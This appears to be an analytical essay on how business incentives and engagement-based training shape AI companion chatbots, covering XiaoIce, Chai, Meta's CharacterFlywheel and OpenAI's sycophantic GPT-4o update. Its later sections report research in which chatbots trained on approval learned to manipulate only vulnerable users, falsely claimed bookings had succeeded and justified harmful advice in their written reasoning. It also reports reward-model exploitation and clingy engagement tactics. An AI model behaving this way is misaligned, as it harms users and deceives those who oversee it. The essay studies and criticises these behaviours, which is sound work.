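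*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single firm that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each plan together. Better replies make advertisements more valuable, so advertising can pay for useful service to people who would get none from a firm that only sold subscriptions. But the firm also makes its middle plans worse, which lets it charge more for an ad-free plan that has not improved. The model assumes that users know how much they value quality. It also measures quality on a single scale, so a companion's reply that helps the user and one that keeps the user hooked could both count as "better" if both made the advertisements more valuable.

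Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, judge advertising more harshly because they assume that some users overestimate how informative ads are. Those users buy too much, and their demand raises prices for everyone else. Offering both ad-supported and paid plans makes the harm worse, and competition does not remove it, as Acemoglu and colleagues found in an earlier version of the paper. This harm comes from what users buy, so it could arise even if a companion never tried to prolong a conversation.

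### How an incumbent's sums differ

A company like Meta has an advertising business to protect as well as one to extend. Time with a companion may come out of time in the feed, where the company already shows advertisements. If the chat itself carries none, a minute of it is worth roughly:

> Extra revenue elsewhere − inference cost − (share of chat time taken from the feed × feed revenue per minute)

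Suppose the feed earns $0.002 a minute, a minute of chat costs $0.001 in inference, and half of all chat time replaces time on the feed. The companion then has to generate $0.002 of extra revenue elsewhere for every minute of chat to break even.

On a social media platform, a companion chatbot competes with the feed for users' time. In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5% in the third quarter, and put the annual revenue rate of Reels, its short-video product, at over $50 billion. A persona that kept someone talking for an hour instead of watching Reels could lose Meta money. Short, frequent chats that bring people back into the app would suit it better. An established platform like Meta may therefore be content to let users end a chat quickly, and care more about having the chatbot message them first the next morning.

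Incumbents also get users almost for free. MiniMax has spent heavily on promotion, whereas Meta can add a button to apps that 3.58 billion people use every day (The Desk, 2026). Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that large platforms can treat character chat as a loss leader, a product offered below cost to bring in other business, while Character.AI must pay for inference from much smaller revenues.

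A firm that distributes a companion through its existing apps loses less when users abandon the companion. Someone who gives up on a Meta persona usually still has Instagram, so Meta loses only the value of the chats, whereas Replika's maker loses the customer. A firm like Meta can therefore experiment with a clingy character more safely, provided that the user's irritation doesn't spread to the rest of the app.

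The extra revenue elsewhere can come from what users reveal. Meta, for example, uses chats with its AI to choose advertisements. Better targeting has considerable value. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced Facebook users' targeted advertisements with ones meant for other people, clicks fell sharply and time on the site fell by 13% in the long run. According to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, most companion firms feed intimate data back into their own models and do not make their money mainly by selling it into advertising markets. For a firm that does use chats for advertising, the user's answer to the question about their sister may be worth more than the extra minutes of conversation.

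The incumbent has more to lose as well. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists among its risk factors lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram cause "social media addiction" and that Meta violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The company reports that litigation over its services to younger users has increased, and it expects more. A companion that fostered dependence would give plaintiffs more to sue over, and the damages could far exceed what the companion earned.

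### When restraint pays

Advertisers and users can both push an ad-funded firm towards restraint. Advertisers don't want their brands beside sexual or disturbing conversations, and users who feel manipulated may leave and tell their friends. Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher behind the caregiving argument, found in experiments that manipulative farewells lengthened chats. But he warned developers that some of the tactics risk lost users, bad word of mouth and legal liability, as reported in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

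Advertisers put the most pressure on a firm when their ads appear inside the chat or when screenshots of a conversation reach the press. They put much less pressure on it when the ads appear elsewhere. A shoe company that advertises on Instagram, for example, cannot know that a user's late-night conversation with a companion chatbot helped select that user to see its ad. Advertisers also object mainly to content that looks bad, and a friendly nightly chat looks harmless even when the user has stopped seeing friends.

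Concern for users' trust restrains a firm if it is patient and its users can recognise bad treatment and go elsewhere. This concern matters most to an incumbent when disappointed users would leave the whole platform. Suppose each user's future time in the feed is worth $60 to the advertising firm. In the earlier example, clinging earns the firm an extra $1.50 per user, so clinging would lose money overall if it drove more than one user in forty off the platform.

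A companion maker that starts without advertising may adopt it later, after its users have grown attached. Platform Papers, a newsletter on research into digital platforms, argues that successful platforms tend to reject advertising at first, out of concern for user experience or reputation, and adopt it once they have matured and it has become highly profitable.

Neither kind of pressure does much to reduce dependence. Under policy C users stay longer, so the firm has no churn to worry about. Users may not complain either, because *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* observes that people often blame distress from companion use on the user's lack of self-control. A firm then has little commercial reason to limit dependence unless courts, regulators or the press connect the harm to the product. Outsiders have been readiest to make that connection when the users are children. Tom's Guide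 (2026) reported in January that Meta had paused teenagers' access to its AI characters as concerns about safety and oversight grew.

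## How does a business metric become a chatbot's behaviour?

Nobody can simply tell a language model to raise thirty-day retention, because a single reply doesn't show whether the user will be back in a month. A firm that wants the metric to rise has to turn it into a score for individual replies, and then favour the replies that score well. The usual process has six steps:

1. The app logs what the user does after each reply, such as writing again, asking for a different answer, pressing a thumbs-up button or closing the app.
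2. Engineers convert the log into labels, for example 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not.
3. They train a reward model to predict the label from the conversation and the reply.
4. They use its scores to choose which replies users see, or to train the chatbot to write more replies like the high-scoring ones.
5. They run an A/B test of the new version against the old one.
6. They ship the new version if the metric rises, and start again with its logs.

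If the labels record what users did, such as writing again, the firm is training directly on engagement. If they record what someone liked, such as a thumbs-up or a paid annotator's choice between two replies, it is training on approval. A firm that leaves engagement out of training can still use it at launch, by keeping whichever version people use more.

Training labels can shape a chatbot in much finer detail than a launch decision can. A training run may use millions of labels and affect the wording of single sentences, whereas a firm that uses an A/B test to decide what to launch only learns which of two finished versions people used more. But a firm that chooses between versions every month can still change its chatbot a great deal in a year.

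### From scores to replies

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The chatbot drafts *n* replies to the conversation so far, *x*, and the software shows the user only the one with the highest score *r*:

> Shown reply = the *y* among *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* with the largest *r*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose one in ten of the lighthouse keeper's draft replies to "I should go to bed" is clingy, and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest because users tend to answer them. If the system writes only one draft, the user sees a clingy reply 10% of the time. If it writes four and sends the highest-scoring one, the user sees a clingy reply whenever at least one draft is clingy, which happens 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%, of the time. With sixteen drafts the figure is 81%, even though the language model itself has not changed.

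The alternative is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

> Maximise: average *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and *β* sets the price of moving. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its score:

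> New probability ∝ original probability × *e*<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*</sup>

If clingy replies score one point more than all others, training with a penalty of *β* = 1 raises their share from 10% to 23%. With *β* = 0.5, their share rises to 45%, and with *β* = 0.25, to 86%.

The penalty keeps the text fluent and limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model. But it penalises good and bad changes alike, and it gives little protection against behaviour the original model already shows occasionally, such as pleading with a user to stay.

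### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Years before large language models made companion chatbots common, Microsoft's XiaoIce team chose conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting, as its engagement metric. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn, the chatbot picks a skill or a reply and receives a reward from the user's response, with the aim of maximising expected turns per session. In practice, the team took what it called a trial-and-error approach, releasing about one new skill a week and keeping what worked.

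The average conversation grew from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016, compared with 9 for conversations between people in the team's own user study. The average stayed at 23 until 2018, while active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. The team also added voice calls, new countries and new ways of generating replies during these years, so the figures don't show which change lengthened the conversations.

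Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could prolong conversations without pleasing users. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can do this by making the user explain. They therefore averaged conversation length over one to six months, expecting annoyed users to stay away. They also accepted skills, such as controlling smart devices, that shortened sessions but made XiaoIce more useful. This approach discourages prolonging conversations in ways that drive users away, but it does not guard against users becoming dependent on the chatbot.

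The XiaoIce team added limits to discourage overuse. The chatbot ended each session after 30 minutes to make users take breaks, and it could suggest going to bed to someone who tried to start a long conversation at two in the morning. Zhou and colleagues warned that users might become addicted to a personality no human could match.

One XiaoIce conversation, presented as a display of human-like empathy, starts with a tired user who is waiting for a late train and wishes the chatbot good night. XiaoIce answers, "But I am not sleepy yet." A moment later it suggests that they both go to bed, but the conversation continues for about thirty more turns. The user does seem comforted by the end, but a count of turns would record the conversation as a success even if they weren't.

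### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the behaviour of the app's users. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which they had further trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Without training the chatbot further, they used best-of-four selection, in which the chatbot generates four possible replies and the user receives the one that a reward model scores highest.

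Their main label was 0 for the last *K* replies in each conversation and 1 for all earlier ones. With *K* = 1, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. A kind "good night" that ended the conversation would therefore have received a 0, as would a reply so dull that the user gave up.

A reward model trained on 12 million examples of this kind made conversations 51% longer than without a reward model. Using ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while giving the reward model ten times as many parameters added 5.

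Computing costs limited how far the firm could go to lengthen conversations. Choosing from sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened them by another 14%, but it would have quadrupled the inference cost. Each added second of delay in replying also shortened conversations by about 3%, so the team stayed with four drafts.

Irvine and colleagues then followed new users for thirty days to compare reward models trained on different labels. One model predicted whether the user would keep writing, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both.

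| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern shows how a revenue model could affect training. A firm that sold only subscriptions would prefer the reward model for accepted replies to the one for continued writing, while a firm paid by the minute might prefer the reverse. Multiplying session length by retention gives a rough index of total use, which rose 29% with the label for accepted replies, 39% with the one for continued writing and 52% with the combined label. The combined label would suit either firm, so a conflict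 of interest over the label arises only when a firm has none that serves both aims.

Training on users' ratings achieved much less. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, which left little to learn from. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%, and the one that predicted four-star ratings had almost no effect.

The paper is a rough draft in which some results still read "X%". Its abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain stated in the results section is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The A/B tests are still strong evidence that a small reward model can raise engagement, but they don't show that users benefited, because Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer are enjoying themselves and measured nothing that could have contradicted this.

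### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The most direct evidence about an incumbent comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), in which Meta's engineers describe how they built the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They started with Llama 3.1, an openly released Meta language model, and produced fifteen versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, the last eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

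They define their goal as improving "user engagement breadth and depth", and measure both in A/B tests lasting seven days:

> Breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged
>
> Depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

An appendix indicates that total engagement means messages sent. Depth leaves out people who never engage, so it can rise when users lose interest. Suppose five users send 2 messages each and five send 20 each, for a depth of 11. If a new version bores the five light users and they send nothing, depth rises to 20. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to report the two together.

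**Training signals.** Meta's main reward model learned from paid annotators. They saw a character's description and a conversation, and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The reward model's training loss compares the scores of the chosen and rejected replies:

> Loss = −log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>chosen</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>rejected</sub>))

The function *σ* turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the chosen reply two points higher, it assigns an 88% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss shrinks as this probability grows.

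This is an unusual kind of approval training, because the annotators approved of replies for being engaging. They were also in a different position from users, since an annotator who compares two good-night messages during the workday isn't kept awake by the more engaging one.

The team trained further models on real users' behaviour to predict whether someone would write again within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up or a heart, or leave written feedback. It used only the predictions of continued writing and thumbs-up reactions, which affected the chatbot's training indirectly by helping to select training examples. For each user message, a model wrote several replies, the software kept the highest-scoring one if its score passed a threshold, and the chatbot then learned to imitate it.

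Nie and colleagues kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning because the chatbot could too easily exploit their flaws. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn flattery. The predictors could also base a reply's score on the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of the reply's quality. These objections are technical, and the team encourages more research on using such signals in reinforcement learning.

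The reinforcement learning used a drift penalty like the one above, except that it measured drift from a running average of the starting model and later ones. The penalty therefore slowed each step of training but allowed the chatbot to move further from the starting model over time.

The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. The last column is the win rate, which is how often the reward model ranked the new version's reply above the old version's when both answered real users' messages.

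| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
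| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but their figures show that only six did. For four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The gains are substantial for a mature product, and because assignment was random, the new versions probably caused them. Overall engagement also grew over the period, though the team doesn't attribute all of that growth to the model.

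Smaller tests helped show what produced the gains. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version brought a further 2.1% gain, mainly from letting the character decide when to send a picture. Training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%, which gives the firm a reason to keep collecting new ones.

V12 was the clearest failure. On real users' messages, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's far more often than not, but in conversations with Meta's own testers the previous version usually scored higher, and users wrote less. Training had optimised the chatbot for the reward model's scores instead of the user preferences those scores were meant to represent. The team then set a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and reports that later versions kept to it, yet V14 reached 68.1% and had the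 largest gain in breadth. V12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its win rates on users' messages and in testers' conversations.

The warning sign worked because V12 lowered engagement. If users had written more to a version that made them worse off, the same check would have shown an improvement.

Meta applied the safety standards of Llama 3.1. Automatic classifiers screened new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and people reviewed unclear cases. Before release, a new version also had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These measures mainly target forbidden content. Nie and colleagues publish no rate of safety violations and no measure of loneliness, sleep, dependence or well-being, although they say conversations on the platform centre partly on well-being.

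They did track refusals and preaching as faults to reduce. The share of replies that wrongly refused a harmless request fell, but the size of the drop is unclear. For real users' messages, the text reports a fall from over 20% to under 5%, but the full results show a fall from 48.8% to 20.4%. Fewer needless refusals are good for users, and less preaching probably is too, though the language model that scored the replies may rate a character as preachy for telling someone to put the phone down and sleep.

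Two features of the method make it harder for the model to learn slow manipulation. Reinforcement learning improved single replies within a fixed conversation rather than a strategy across many conversations, and the A/B tests lasted only a week. Gradually drawing users away from their friends would therefore do little to raise the model's score in either. But if the model picked up this habit for another reason, the tests would be too short to detect the harm. The work also doesn't cover proactive messages, which Meta developed in a project called Omni.

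### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT is a general assistant and carried no advertisements at the time, so problems like this can arise without advertising revenue.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that reached all users on 25 April. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

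OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changing the weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher overall, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

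OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. The new model did well on its standard tests, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

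By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It edited the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good.

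Later reporting attributes the decision more to usage. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI itself cites users liking the model rather than returning to it. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure.

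The thumbs-up signal cannot explain everything. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were already receiving strange emails in March, a month before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. An earlier training method may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted on a personal website, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, collected millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, so the method seems to have made the model more popular without making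 it much more capable.

The Decoder, drawing on the New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the outcomes could be, but not how common they were or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

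OpenAI remained under pressure to grow after it made the model safer. In October 2025, executives worried that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, so they declared a "code orange" and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising. The company missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and keeping subscribers remained difficult, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

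### Which firm did what

The four firms used engagement at different points, and the evidence for each differs in strength.

| Firm | Training or selecting replies on engagement | Training on approval | Judging versions by engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (XiaoIce) | Stated as the design objective, but pursued by trial and error | Not shown | Yes, by turns per session |
| Chai | Yes, by choosing replies that users were likely to answer | Yes, but with little gain | Yes, by conversation length and retention |
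| Meta | In part, by helping to choose training examples | Yes, with annotators ranking replies by how engaging they were | Yes, by breadth and depth over seven days |
| OpenAI | Not shown | Yes, with users' ratings and, reportedly, their choices between replies | Yes, reportedly by whether users came back |

The accounts from Microsoft, Chai and Meta come from staff who were proud of the results. They had no reason to invent an interest in engagement, though they might have exaggerated their success. OpenAI's account of its approval training is credible because the company was admitting a mistake, but the claim that return rates decided the launch depends on journalists' sources.

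Judging versions by engagement is the only practice that appears in all four rows. It is also the hardest for outsiders to detect, because it leaves no trace in the training data or the reward model. A firm that always chose the version best at keeping people talking could still truthfully deny training its companion to do so.

### When only a few users reward manipulation

All of these firms relied on averages, which can hide what a chatbot does to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already had safety training, to earn thumbs-up ratings from another language model playing the user.

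The chatbot learned bad behaviour within a few rounds when every simulated user was willing to reward it. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In a booking task where the software always failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had succeeded, because users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model behaved badly towards them and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else, even when the descriptions did not say outright that the users were gullible.

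Training favours manipulating only the users who are susceptible to it, because that earns the most approval. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and an honest reply earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time from any user, while a manipulative one earns it 90% of the time from susceptible users and 10% of the time from the rest. Being honest with everyone earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and manipulating everyone earns one about 12% of the time. Manipulating only the susceptible users and being honest with the rest raises the average to 60.6%.

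In an A/B test, that version would look like a very slight improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find two bad ones on average. A companion may also have plenty of information to tell users apart, because its memory can hold months of confessions about loneliness, family conflict and drinking.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some tasks. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests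 for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers also let some models write out their reasoning before replying, and these models almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a firm that read it to check for manipulation could be falsely reassured.

The experiment's main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward manipulation and supplied the clues that identified them. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to increase the harm. The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeted manipulation when the opportunity exists, and similar results with Google's larger Gemma 2 models suggest that the effect is not limited to one model. It doesn't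 show how many users of a real companion would reward such treatment, though Meta's finding that real users tend to give thumbs-ups where flattery is common suggests that some would.

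## Is there an unmet demand for friends that AI can fill?

Mark Zuckerberg has defended launching whichever version of a companion people use most by arguing that people mostly use what is good for them. He made this argument in spring 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, and linked it to a claim that Americans have far fewer friends than they want.

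### What Zuckerberg argued

Patel asked how to make sure people's relationships with AI are healthy. Zuckerberg thought a company should keep asking that question as it saw how people behaved, but that being too prescriptive in advance "often cuts off value". He designs products on the assumption that "people are smart" and can judge what is worth having. He argued that when a designer disapproves of something users find valuable, the users are usually right and the designer hasn't yet understood why.

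He then said that the average American has fewer than three friends and "demand for meaningfully more", which he put at about fifteen, beyond which people are too busy. Since people feel alone more than they would like, he expected society to find the vocabulary to explain why things like virtual therapists and girlfriends add value to people's lives, and why their users are rational.

404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* went on in its headline to call his chatbots the answer. Zuckerberg did not say that chatbots should supply the twelve missing friends, but the reading is fair, because a shortage of friends supports his case only if AI can relieve some of it. He also qualified the claim. He raised the worry that AI might replace in-person connection and answered "probably not", since physical connection is better in many ways when people can have it. He accepted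 that products occasionally do harm, and he called the field very early. His main example of what people already did with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, was getting help with human relationships, by preparing for a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss.

Patel was mostly optimistic too, but doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. He worried that new devices would remove the last friction before people got "totally reward-hacked by our technology". Zuckerberg repeated that people have a good sense of what they want, then turned to the design of smart glasses.

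### Three friends or fifteen

Zuckerberg named no source for either number. The first number resembles the results of a May 2021 survey by the Survey Center on American Life, part of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The survey asked roughly 2,000 adults how many close friends they had, not counting relatives. Twelve per cent had none, up from 3% in a 1990 Gallup survey, and 49% had three or fewer. The Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,000 adults a similar question in July 2023, and 8% had no close friends, 53% had between one and four, and 38% had five or more.

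Neither survey supports an average below three. If 49% of people have three close friends or fewer, the median is three or four, and the mean is higher because 13% reported ten or more. Both surveys asked about *close* friends, whereas Zuckerberg spoke of people someone "would consider friends", a looser description that should produce a larger number.

The evidence for "fifteen" is weaker. Neither survey reported how many friends people would like to have, and 72% of Pew's respondents with at least one close friend were very or completely satisfied with the quality of their friendships. Zuckerberg may have had in mind the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that people typically have about fifteen good friends. But that estimate is of friendships people already keep up, so if it described the average American, there would be no gap to fill.

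Many people are nonetheless lonely, and the rise in the share with no close friends is a serious finding. However, the surveys do not measure an unmet demand for twelve more friends per person.

### What a chatbot can stand in for

People who want more friends may want someone who will drive them home from hospital, introduce them to other people, ask for their help, or choose their company over someone else's. A chatbot can offer conversation and attention at any hour, so it is a reasonable substitute for a friend only when those are mainly what a person lacks.

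Zuckerberg's remark about people being too busy also weakens his case. If a lack of time keeps people from having more friends, an hour with an AI companion leaves them even less time for friends.

His trust in users' judgement is a version of what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose. He told Patel that Meta steers its models by the value people report, what they say they want, and "what their revealed preferences are". The inference is sound when someone buys a sandwich, because they soon know whether it was good. A companion comforts the user immediately, but any effect on the user's friendships takes months to appear and has many other possible causes. Users also never see how those months would have gone without the companion. Some of what users do is also impulsive, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model this can lead to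 longer sessions that leave people worse off.

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that six in ten often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely. Those who did rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet scrolling short videos was the only online activity associated with lower life satisfaction after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This may be because unhappy people scroll more. Still, if scrolling and seeing a friend feel equally helpful, users' ratings are a poor guide to which of them does lasting good.

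A companion can also relieve loneliness that would otherwise have led the user to seek out other people. Suppose someone feels lonely on twenty evenings a month and rings a friend on six of them. With a companion, all twenty evenings feel better, but the person rings a friend on only two. An app that measured only whether users felt less lonely after each chat would record twenty successes and miss the four lost phone calls. Talking to the companion could instead give the user the confidence to ring a friend on eight evenings. A study would have to count the phone calls to tell these two cases apart.

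A chatbot can displace friends without taking up time that would have gone to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and boosted their esteem, but over time it made dealing with other people feel like more effort. A friend who sometimes disagrees compares badly with a chatbot that never does. Developers can reduce sycophancy, so this harm is an argument against sycophantic companions more than against companions in general.

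### The best case

Zuckerberg's argument is most persuasive for people with few alternatives. Someone who is housebound, works nights, or cannot talk openly to anyone nearby might otherwise spend the evening alone watching television. An AI companion then displaces little human contact, and even modest comfort is a gain. Disapproval from outsiders is not evidence that the companion harms such a person.

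Companions may also help people get better at human relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists several possible benefits, including rehearsing sensitive conversations and receiving support over long periods without exhausting a human carer. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which men completed a guided dating simulation over three months and reported notable drops in loneliness and distress. That programme was meant to help the men date people, whereas an open-ended companion usually has no goal beyond its own use.

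Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed sixteen people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Participants reported better well-being, milder symptoms of mental illness and new social skills, and some felt more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said it had left them less interested in dating people. Because these reports conflict, deferring to users' judgement requires deciding which reports to trust. The sample is small, and Chen and Hiniker found participants partly through online communities devoted to companions, where enthusiasts are likely to be over-represented.

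Whether companions benefit the people with the fewest alternatives is less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. They may have been worse off to begin with, so the finding does not show that the companion harmed them. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that these users benefit just because they have little to lose.

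### An evening's relief

The experiments most favourable to companions measure how people feel straight after using one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to different activities and measured their loneliness before and after. According to the usability site UX Tigers, loneliness fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to an AI companion, and by the same amount among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference. In another experiment, participants used a companion daily for a week, and it kept relieving their loneliness.

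Feeling heard explained much of the effect. That fits another result in the same data, where loneliness fell by 10 points among people the researchers had falsely told that the companion was human. The extra 3 points may be due to chance, but they suggest that lonely people partly want another person to listen.

These results establish that the relief is real, but not whether AI can substitute for friends, because the human in the comparison was a stranger. A single conversation with a stranger has none of the shared history that makes friends valuable, and is too short to build any.

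SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial that gave such a relationship time to develop. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester university students into three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with a companion chatbot designed to be highly supportive, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot group did no better than the journal group.

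De Freitas cautions that the students in this trial who were paired with a person had met that person briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The face-to-face meeting is also a clue to what the chatbot couldn't provide, since a fellow student might turn up at lunch and know other people worth meeting. A firm that runs the world's largest social networks could act on this result by introducing lonely users to one another, which is closer to what Zuckerberg's average American is said to want.

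### What happens over several weeks

The best-known longer trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less.

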